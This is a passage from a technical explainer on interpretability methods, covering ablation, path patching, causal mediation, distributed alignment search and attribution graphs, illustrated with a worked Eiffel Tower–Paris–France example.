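
Ordinary patching can also fail to distinguish a mediator from an amplifier. Suppose the tower activates the France feature directly, while the Paris feature, which also responds to the tower, boosts the France signal. Changing either the tower or the Paris feature then affects the France feature, just as it would in a chain from tower to Paris to France. To separate the two arrangements, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which changes only what one component sends to another.

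### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Ablation replaces an activation with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on an unrelated text (resampling), so it doesn't need a matched prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer matched prompts, because ablation removes everything the activation contributes, including information about grammar or topic that is irrelevant to the question. They consider the average slightly better than zero, which has no special meaning for most activations.

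Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare the three methods on one scale. For an activation with one value on the clean prompt and another on the matched prompt, the dose of any replacement is

k = (clean value − replacement) / (clean value − matched value)

A dose of 0 changes nothing, and a dose of 1 swaps the activation completely. As an invented example, suppose a neuron has the value 6 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and 4 on the Colosseum prompt.

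| Replacement | New value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the Colosseum prompt | 4 | 1 |
| Average over many texts | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Zero | 0 | 3 |
| Value from an unrelated text | 7 | −0.5 |

Zero ablation moves the activation three times as far as a full swap does, and this particular resampling strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove. The researcher doesn't choose the size of these changes relative to a full swap. It depends on the data, differs from one prompt to the next, and becomes extreme when the two prompts produce nearly equal values.

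This is less of a problem for sparse features. If the Paris feature has an activation of 10 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and 0 on the Colosseum prompt, zero ablation gives it the same value as patching in its activation from the Colosseum prompt. Zero is also the activation it would have on text unrelated to Paris.

Ablation can also affect parts of the model that the researcher did not touch. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model divides the stream's vector by a measure of its size. Removing something from the stream usually makes the vector shorter, so the division leaves everything else in it larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for one attention head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct prediction. The rest of the stream grew in 91% of cases when they replaced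 the head's output with a resampled one, 99% when they used its average and 100% when they used zero.

### Two features for "green"

A swap also requires choosing the right Paris feature from what may be several candidates. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example with the question "What is the color of grass?". Two features in similar middle layers are active on the same token of the prompt. Both respond to text about green, and both directly favour words for green. Inhibiting Feature B changes the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting Feature A has no effect.

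Feature A connects to later features for the hexadecimal codes that web pages use for colours, while Feature B connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting Feature A did change the answer, from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

To see whether such connections are useful more generally, Anthropic's researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature would change the answer to a given prompt if inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

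| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it favours | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections improved the ranking more than the favoured words did, but even with all three kinds of information it was not much better than chance. With only ten groups, the differences between the rows are also uncertain, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The green example is more persuasive than the ranking test because the researchers correctly predicted a prompt on which Feature A would matter.

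A Paris feature could be active on the Eiffel Tower prompt and have no effect on the France feature because the model uses it for something else, such as French postal addresses. Removing it would then look like evidence for parallel activation even if another Paris feature activated the France feature. Because a negative result applies only to the feature removed, a researcher who wanted to rule out a chain would have to remove every active feature that represents Paris, or at least those with strong connections to the France feature.

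### Directions that work for the wrong reason

Some researchers train a direction to patch instead of taking one from an SAE or a transcoder. In distributed alignment search (DAS), they look for the direction that changes the model's answer in the desired way when they patch it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching such a direction can change the answer even though the model does not normally use that direction.

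Their explanation combines two perpendicular directions. The disconnected direction differs between the prompts but does not affect any later component. The dormant direction has the same value on both prompts, but would affect later components if it changed. Suppose the activation is (4, 0) on the Eiffel Tower prompt and (0, 0) on the Colosseum prompt, where the first number is the disconnected direction and the second is the dormant one. Copying the whole activation changes only the first number, so the answer stays the same.

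Now suppose the researcher patches only the diagonal halfway between the two directions. The Eiffel Tower activation extends 4/√2, or about 2.8, along that diagonal. Moving the Colosseum activation the same distance along it gives (2, 2). The second number is no longer zero, so the patch has activated a route that was inactive on both prompts, and the model may answer "France".

Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in factual recall and in a task where the model must choose between two names. They expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components, because many directions in an MLP's internal activations don't affect its output. They consider patches in the residual stream less vulnerable.

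Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics allows another description, in which the component contains two genuine routes whose effects normally cancel out, and the patch disturbs only one of them. They reject this description mainly because it would require perfectly balanced pairs of routes in very many layers.

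The problem can be detected whichever description is right. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, the diagonal contributes +2 and the direction perpendicular to it contributes −2, for a total of zero. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the remainder shifts the answer in the opposite direction, so a larger effect doesn't mean that the part represents the concept more purely.

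The training objective seems to cause most of the excess. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, training the direction to match the network's own effect instead of producing an ever larger one, and most of the excess disappeared.

Before drawing conclusions from a trained Paris direction, a researcher should also copy the whole activation at the same place. If copying the direction alone has a larger effect than copying the whole activation, it may be working through a route that the model doesn't normally use. SAE features should be less prone to this, since SAE training doesn't use the answer.

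### Later layers that compensate

If a researcher removes the Paris feature and the France feature stays active, later layers may have compensated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's original answer. In one example, when they disrupted layer 18, layer 20 contributed more. Some later MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

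Rushing and Nanda studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the final score minus the change in the head's own contribution. If removing a head takes away a contribution of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3. The heads they studied were rarely repaired in full, and the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the loss. They estimate that dividing by the vector's size made up for roughly 30% of a head's contribution on average.

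They also found neurons that partly cancel a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of "France" and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3, which makes it look as if the neuron were compensating for the missing head.

More recent work suggests that much compensation is of this kind. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers weakened the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how 81 later components responded. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then jump. Of the 68, 52 worked against the main neurons. Straight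 lines fitted to the responses at three levels of weakening also predicted the responses at two other levels fairly well.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar opposition between whole layers during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer before it wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote part of it back.

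None of these experiments tested a chain of features such as Paris and France, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether the Hydra effect applies to features. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task. But if a later layer normally subtracts some of the Paris signal, removing Paris also removes the subtraction, and France's activation will fall by less than Paris contributed. If a later layer restores the Paris signal, France may stay active even if only Paris activates it.

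A researcher could detect the second problem by measuring the Paris feature after the ablation, and could then suppress Paris at every later layer too. They could also hold other components at their original values, as Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues did with attention heads in GPT-2 small. Replacing Paris with Rome is another safeguard, because compensation could keep France active but would not explain why Italy appears.

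### When either cause is enough

An effect is overdetermined if it has two causes, either of which would have been sufficient alone. The name-copying heads of GPT-2 small and their backups are a well-studied case. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model has to answer "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three attention heads that mainly produce the name. The lead of "Mary" over "John" changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight other heads made up for the loss. Removing both sets did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

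Testing one component at a time will therefore miss a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in every such test on the intact model. To find backups, they measure the effect of removing each candidate with the main heads in place and again without them, then rank candidates by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads and not just on disrupting the model.

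The same comparison works for the Eiffel Tower. The researcher removes the tower's direct signal to the France feature, first with the Paris feature present and then with it removed, and records how much the France feature's activation falls each time.

| Wiring | Fall with Paris present | Fall with Paris removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parallel | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
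| Redundant | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The growth equals the negative of the interaction between the two signals. In the redundant wiring, the direct signal appears irrelevant until Paris is removed.

Accounts differ on what the backup heads do before anyone removes the main ones. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they tested in the same circuit respond in proportion to the main signal and work against it, which would make them active all along. Removing both sets of heads exposes the redundancy in either case.

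### Combinations the model does not normally produce

Separating the tower from Paris creates a state that ordinary text would rarely, if ever, produce, and nothing in training pushed the model to handle it sensibly. Rushing and Nanda warn that results from unusual states are easy to misread. They first assumed that self-repair in models was a purposeful mechanism, then found that part of the effect came from dividing the vector by its size.

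To reduce the disturbance, they suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding that division fixed, or patching single paths. The strength of the replacement also matters. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, later components responded in a regular way as long as the activation stayed between its values on the two matched prompts, but the response levelled off when the activation was pushed well beyond that range. The Rome feature should therefore be about as active as it is on the Colosseum prompt. If Italy appears only when Rome is ten times stronger, the experiment shows little about how the model handles the original prompt.

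If an intervention on a feature at normal strength doesn't change the model's behaviour, that isn't conclusive either. Patrawala and colleagues point out that earlier researchers sometimes had to amplify features to ten times their highest natural activation before the behaviour changed, and suggest that corrections by the next layer may be the reason.

Replacing the Paris feature with a Lyon feature at the same strength can help distinguish a real dependence from general disruption. Placing the Eiffel Tower in Lyon is about as unnatural as placing it in Rome, but Lyon is also in France. If the model has a chain from city to country that works for both Lyon and Rome, the France feature should stay active after the change to Lyon and be replaced by Italy after the change to Rome. If France disappears in both cases, the intervention may have damaged the computation, or the model may link Paris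 to France but not Lyon to France. Running the model on a prompt about Lyon would help decide between these explanations.

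## Tests that separate direct from indirect effects

Replacing the Paris feature with the Rome feature shows whether the France feature depends on the city, but the rest of the model can also change in response to the swap. To measure the effect along one route, a researcher has to hold the other routes fixed. The basic method comes from causal mediation analysis. The researcher changes the cause but keeps the mediator, an intermediate variable through which the cause acts, at its old value. Alternatively, the researcher leaves the cause alone and gives the mediator the value it would have taken if the cause had changed.

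### Holding a mediator fixed

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to gender bias in GPT-2 and similar models. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", it gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The change from one ratio to the other is the total effect.

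The mediator was a neuron at the position of "nurse", an attention head, or a group of either. The direct effect was the change in the model's output when "nurse" was replaced with "man" but the mediator kept its value from the "nurse" prompt. The indirect effect was the change when "nurse" stayed in the prompt but the mediator took its value from the "man" prompt.

A few components accounted for most of the indirect effect. On sentences that test whom a pronoun refers to, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is not linear. Other tasks show large interactions, so this result may not hold for the example of Paris and France.

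An indirect effect measured this way includes every path from the mediator to the output. The Paris feature could raise the score of the word "France" by activating the France feature, or it could raise the score directly. To separate these two effects, an experiment must control individual connections.

### Path patching

Path patching provides that control. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to study the name task described earlier, in which GPT-2 small has to work out that John gave the drink to Mary. Each experiment has a sender, which is one attention head, and a receiver, which is either an input to later heads or the model's final state. It takes four runs:

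1. Run the original sentence and save the activations.
2. Run the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats, and save those activations too.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the second run and hold every other attention head at its original output. Let the MLPs and the normalisation steps recompute. Record what now reaches the receiver.
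4. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it compute as usual. Measure how much the right name's lead over the wrong one changes.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks any route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Wang and colleagues started with the final state as the receiver and found three heads that directly raise the score of the right name and two that lower it. They then used the inputs of those three heads as the receiver, found four heads that affect them, and continued backwards until they had a circuit of 26 heads.

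"Direct" effects in this experiment include routes through MLPs, which suits a study of attention heads. But in the Eiffel Tower case, an MLP may write the Paris feature. If the researcher lets that MLP recompute, the measured effect combines the route from the tower through Paris to France with the route that skips Paris. To separate the two, the researcher also has to hold the MLP's output fixed.

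Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the residual stream. For an input x, the final vector is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each route to the end of the network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each appearance its own copy of the input:

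f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The copies can now come from different prompts. If f₀ writes Paris and f₁ writes France, x₃ controls the route through Paris and x₂ controls the direct route from the tower to f₁. This applies Pearl's concept of a path-specific effect to a network.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a two-step chain this way in a small two-layer model. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can predict "athan" by finding the earlier "N" and copying what followed it. According to the standard explanation, one attention head records at each position which token came before, and a head in the next layer finds the position where that token was "N". The routes in this explanation accounted for 28% of what the second-layer heads contributed. The figure rose to 73.5% when the researchers added routes for longer matches and for a general tendency to repeat earlier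 words. The simple chain was part of the mechanism, but the same heads also used other information.

### Two tests for the Eiffel Tower

The first test changes the landmark in the prompt while holding the city features fixed. The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and records the Paris and Rome features at every layer and position. Then they run the Colosseum prompt and overwrite both features with the recorded values. Rome has to be overwritten too, because the Colosseum would otherwise activate it and Rome might activate Italy. If the features form a chain, France becomes active even though the prompt names the Colosseum, whereas if the input activates them in parallel, Italy becomes active.

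In the second test, the researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and replaces the Paris feature with the Rome feature, while holding the components that carry other information about the tower at their original outputs. If the features form a chain, the Italy feature becomes active. If the input activates each feature separately, the France feature stays active. Holding the other components fixed also keeps a backup route from switching on when Paris disappears, which the plain swap does not do. If the France feature stays active in the plain swap but not in this test, a backup route was probably keeping it active.

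Holding too much fixed causes a different error. Suppose Paris activates a "French city" feature, which then activates France. A researcher who holds everything fixed except the connection from Paris to France also holds the "French city" feature fixed, which breaks the chain and makes Paris appear to have no effect. Running the second test twice helps, once with only the direct connection open and once with the later layers free to recompute. If Italy appears only in the second run, the model takes at least one more step between the city and the country, or it uses attention in a way the first run blocked.

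Both tests make a chain of features look parallel if it runs through a second Paris feature that the researcher overlooked. That feature switches off in the first test, because the prompt names the Colosseum, and stays on in the second. The tests can therefore give the same result even when the researcher has missed a copy of the Paris feature.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that path patching can show that a set of routes is sufficient without showing that it is complete. If a group of identical components decides an answer by majority vote, any majority of them fully explains the answer, and the rest seem irrelevant. Similarly, when the Paris route and the direct route are redundant, holding Paris active on the Colosseum prompt activates France fully, as it would in a chain, but unlike in a chain, Italy is active as well.

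### Blocking the handoff

Both tests treat Paris and France as separate features computed in separate steps. They can't rule out cross-layer superposition, as in the earlier example where layers 12, 13 and 14 each write a third of the France vector.

The handoff test blocks only what the earlier layer passes to the later ones. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can subtract layer 12's output from the vector that layers 13 and 14 read while leaving it in the stream. If those layers weren't using that output, they write the same amounts as before, and the France feature stays at full strength.

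| What the layers do | France after removing layer 12's output | France after blocking only the handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 writes Paris, and layer 14 reads it and writes France | 0 | 0 |
| Layers 12, 13 and 14 each write a third of France | 2/3 | 1 |

As with ablation, the researcher should hold the normalisation at its original scale. A layer in between may also have copied the Paris feature, and the researcher then has to block that copy too. If the Paris feature is at the token "Tower" and the France feature is at "of", an attention head carries the information between them, and the researcher has to change that head's input.

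Even if blocking the path from layer 12 to layer 14 weakens the France signal, the model may not be working in two steps, because layer 14 might only be amplifying a weak France signal from layer 12. The researcher also needs to check that layer 12 writes something substantially different from the France signal.

### Reading the results together

The next table gives the expected results for the four wirings defined earlier, again assuming that Italy is wired the same way as France.

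| Wiring | Colosseum prompt, Paris held | Eiffel Tower prompt, Rome swapped in | Eiffel Tower prompt, Paris handoff blocked | Easiest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | France | Italy | France disappears | Calling it parallel because a copy of Paris was left in place |
| Parallel | Italy | France | France stays | Calling it a chain because the swap also moved the landmark's identity |
| Joint | A trace of France | A trace of Italy | France disappears | Calling it a pure chain because France needs Paris |
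| Redundant | Both | Both | France stays | Calling it parallel because France survives without Paris |

The joint row is the hardest to interpret because an intervention that damages the model could also leave both countries almost inactive. The comparison with Lyon helps less here than it does for a chain. In a joint wiring, a Lyon feature might fail to activate France because it doesn't fit with the tower's direct signal. A better check is to restore both the tower's direct signal and the Paris feature on the Colosseum prompt. If France returns to its normal strength, it probably needs both.

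### Attention patterns and baselines

The result of each test also depends on whether attention patterns are held fixed. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, and the resulting attention pattern determines where it reads. The head then copies information, called values, from those positions. Holding the patterns fixed makes the rest of the calculation much simpler, but it excludes any effect a feature has on where heads read.

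Effects that pass through attention patterns can be large, as in GPT-2 small's name task. The four heads that Wang and colleagues found in their second step change the queries of the name-copying heads, which makes those heads attend less to the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with ones that pointed to the wrong name, the right name's lead went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the wrong name now led by about as much as the right one had. A test with fixed attention patterns would have missed this effect, because the name-copying heads would have kept attending to the right name.

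Similarly, in the Eiffel Tower prompt, the model might compute a France feature at "Tower", while a Paris feature at "of" helps an attention head attend to "Tower". If the researcher holds the attention pattern fixed and replaces Paris with Rome, the head still copies the France feature to the end of the prompt. The input then appears to activate Paris and France separately, even though Paris influences whether France reaches the end of the prompt.

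The baseline, the prompt or value that supplies the replacement, also determines what a test measures. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it usually completes with another number. Adding random noise to the input of one attention head lowered the probability of a number from 88.1% to 82.5%. Replacing the number in that head's input with a different one lowered it only to 88.0%. They suspect that the head helps the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, which would explain the difference, because noise removes that information while a different number preserves it.

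For the same reason, noise in place of "Eiffel Tower" could remove the information that the prompt names a landmark, and that loss alone might make France disappear. Substituting "Colosseum" keeps that information and changes the location. An average can remove too little. If the researcher replaces the Paris feature with its average over prompts about Parisian landmarks, Paris stays active and the test changes almost nothing. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name repeats.

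### Testing a whole hypothesis

Causal abstraction tests a complete explanation instead of one route at a time. The researcher writes the explanation as a small algorithm and matches each of its variables to a location in the network. The algorithm is a good description if changing a variable and changing the matching location in the network lead to the same output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) sets out this procedure.

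The change is usually an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have on a different input. In a chain hypothesis for the Eiffel Tower prompt, the landmark determines the city, and the city determines the country. If the city's value is replaced with its value from the Colosseum prompt while the input stays the same, this hypothesis predicts "Italy". In the parallel hypothesis, the landmark determines the city and the country separately, so the same swap predicts "France". The swap therefore distinguishes the two hypotheses, which predict the same answer on every ordinary prompt.

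The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. It depends on which pairs of prompts the researcher picks. If both landmarks are in France, both algorithms predict "France" and the swap can't distinguish them. If 40% of the pairs share a country, a purely parallel model will match the chain's predictions 40% of the time. A researcher should therefore use pairs from different countries and report the scores of both algorithms.

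Path patching can be described as a recursive interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as setting a variable to the value it would have had under another intervention. The second-to-last run of path patching records what reaches the receiver after one change, and the last run inserts the recorded value.

### Learning where the variable lies

An interchange intervention works only if the researcher knows where the network represents the city. DAS, the method behind the trained directions discussed earlier, learns this location. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two neurons:

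h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b

h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is "false". Suppose we try to change only the first input to 1 by copying h₁ from the input (1, 1), where it is 0.60. The sum becomes 1.54, so the output is still "false", although it should be "true" for (1, 1). The swap fails because each neuron mixes both inputs. If we first rotate the two-neuron vector by 20 degrees, each coordinate holds exactly one input, and swapping the first coordinate gives the right output.

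In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS starts with an arbitrary one, rotates the activations from both prompts, swaps a chosen number of coordinates and rotates the result back. Keeping the network's weights fixed, it then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method so that training also determines how many coordinates the variable needs, and applies it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

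Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network trained to compare two pairs of objects and answer whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. DAS found coordinates for the two intermediate results that gave 100% interchange intervention accuracy, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 60%. A different algorithm, in which the network stores the first object until the last step, stayed near 50%, which is chance. The network had learned the intermediate step, and a search restricted to neurons would have missed it.

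Their second experiment gives a reason for caution about the Eiffel Tower case. They trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found what appeared to be a variable for whether the first word implies the second, again with 100% accuracy. But they could split that variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The model had stored the two words together at that location and had not yet computed how they were related.

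A learned "city" variable could likewise contain the identity of the landmark. Swapping it would then make the model treat the Eiffel Tower as the Colosseum, and the model would answer "Italy" even if it derived the country directly from the landmark, without using the city. One way to check is to make the same swap in prompts about other properties, such as the building's height or when it was built. Swapping only the city should not change those answers, so if they change to the Colosseum's, the variable contains more than the city.

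### Can a flexible search fit any hypothesis?

DAS searches for a location where the hypothesis succeeds, so a powerful enough search might find one even if the hypothesis is false. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen if DAS can use any reversible transformation, however complicated, instead of a rotation. Under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs always produce different internal states, any algorithm that solves a task then fits any network that solves it. A chain and a parallel algorithm would both fit perfectly, regardless of how the model solves the task.

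The problem also arose in their experiments. When they used flexible, non-linear transformations to match an algorithm for the name task to Pythia language models, they reached 100% accuracy even in untrained models with random weights. With rotations, accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and approached 100% only in a fully trained model.

Restricting the search to rotations therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks, it couldn't raise the accuracy in small ones, but it did when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search. Language models have large hidden layers too. Makelov and colleagues had also found that a trained direction can work through a normally inactive route. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*,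 Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that even intuitive, desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, and that the examples found in practice result from how the directions were trained and evaluated.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the proof but argues that a good explanation must also predict what the network does on new inputs. A transformation that fits only the examples used to find it does not meet this standard. Results from Sutter and colleagues support this argument. They trained a flexible transformation on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. There is some evidence that variables found with rotations do generalise, since Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that such variables help predict how a model will behave on altered versions of a task.

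I think the reply is convincing as a standard for explanations, though it makes the experiment more demanding.

A researcher would have to find the city variable using one set of landmarks, then test it on landmarks in other cities and countries, and on other questions that depend on the city, such as what the local currency is. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the model, and for the parallel hypothesis, would show how much of the score comes from the method's flexibility.

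### Two links do not always make a chain

Showing that changing the landmark changes the city feature, and in a separate experiment that changing the city feature changes the country feature, does not prove that the landmark affects the country feature through the city feature. Mueller (2024) gives a standard example from philosophy in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

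The same thing happens if the two experiments use different comparisons. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with a landmark in Lyon changes the city from Paris to Lyon, and replacing Paris with Rome changes the country from France to Italy. Both links are real, but the change of landmark leaves the country as France. The changes can also differ in strength. A landmark might raise a feature slightly, while the second experiment has to raise it ten times as much to affect the next feature.

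Mueller cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that guarantee that the links combine. In this example, the Eiffel Tower must lead to Paris and the Colosseum to Rome. Paris must lead to France whichever landmark the prompt names, and the Colosseum and Rome together must lead to a different country. The first Eiffel Tower test checks the condition on Paris by holding Paris in place while the prompt names the Colosseum. Even when these conditions hold, a redundant direct route may exist alongside the chain.

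Mueller expects these conditions to rarely hold for individual neurons or features, since many others usually act on the same target. They are easier to meet at a bottleneck that all the information must pass through, such as the whole residual stream, but that is too coarse to separate Paris from France. It is safer to measure the full route in one experiment by changing the landmark, letting only the resulting change in the city feature through, and recording the country feature.

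Recording an intermediate feature, such as the country feature, as well as the model's answer can also reveal steps that other methods miss. Earlier researchers had mapped the features that Pythia 70M, a very small model, uses to continue a numbered list. One layer 3 feature, which promotes the next item, appeared to have no causes because their method kept only features that clearly affected the output. Mueller repeated the analysis, this time measuring effects on that feature's activation. The analysis found that features for particular numbers in the first layer contributed to features for sequences of numbers in the next, which contributed to features for increasing sequences in the layer after that.

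## Feature graphs and how they can hide or invent intermediate steps

In the tests described so far, a researcher has to guess that Paris might lie between the Eiffel Tower and France before holding the Paris feature fixed. Attribution graphs can suggest intermediate steps that nobody has guessed. Each graph shows which features are active on one prompt and how much each contributes to later features and to the model's answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the current form of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, credits the method with making circuit analysis easier. However, the graph describes a substitute for the model, and the substitute may reach the same answer as the model by different steps.

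### The cross-layer transcoder

The substitute is usually a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Like a feature in an ordinary, per-layer transcoder, a CLT feature reads at one layer, but it can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of the features that read there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ) x(ℓ))

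JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write there:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Training rewards a close match between the estimates and the real MLP outputs, summed over all layers, and penalises activity. The penalty for one feature is

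λ · tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a)

where a is the feature's activation, λ and c are constants, and ‖d‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. In the Eiffel Tower example, a CLT could learn a single tower feature at layer 5 that writes a Paris vector at layer 12 and a France vector at layer 20.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with its largest CLT, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test prompts were ones the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

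Half is too low for studying a particular prompt, so they build a local replacement model for each one. They keep the attention patterns and normalisation from the original run, and at every layer and position they add the CLT's error, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's estimate. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. This match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way, because even a CLT with random features would match once its errors were added.

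### From active features to a graph

The graph has nodes for the active features, the prompt tokens, the likely next tokens and the errors. An error node represents the difference added back at one layer and position. It has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, because the CLT does not explain that difference.

As with per-layer transcoders, the connection, or edge, from one feature to another has a weight equal to the source's activation multiplied by a linear weight. The linear weight is the sum over the routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. It leaves out routes through other features, so an edge measures the source's direct effect when all other features are treated as possible mediators. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to the value it receives before the threshold.

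Here is an invented example. The France feature receives 3 from the Paris feature (an activation of 5 times a weight of 0.6), 1 from a tower feature (10 times 0.1) and 1 from an error node. Its input is 5, of which Paris supplies 60% and the other two 20% each. To measure influence over several steps, Ameisen and colleagues put such shares into a matrix A, ignoring minus signs, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A² then gives the influence over two-step routes and A³ over three-step routes. The total is

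B = A + A² + A³ + …

If the Paris feature receives all its input from the tower, the tower's direct influence on France is 0.2 and its influence through Paris is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The table compares this example with the two pure cases.

| Wiring | Tower to France in one step (A) | Tower to France through Paris (A²) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parallel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Invented example | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

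The missing 0.2 in the last row comes from the error node, and the graph cannot show whether that part depends on Paris. Error nodes sometimes dominate a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

The shares also don't depend on a feature's threshold. Suppose France receives 3 from Paris and 2 from the tower, so the graph shows 60% and 40%. If France's threshold is 1.5, either input alone would activate it, which makes the two routes redundant. If its threshold is 4, it needs both inputs, as in the joint wiring.

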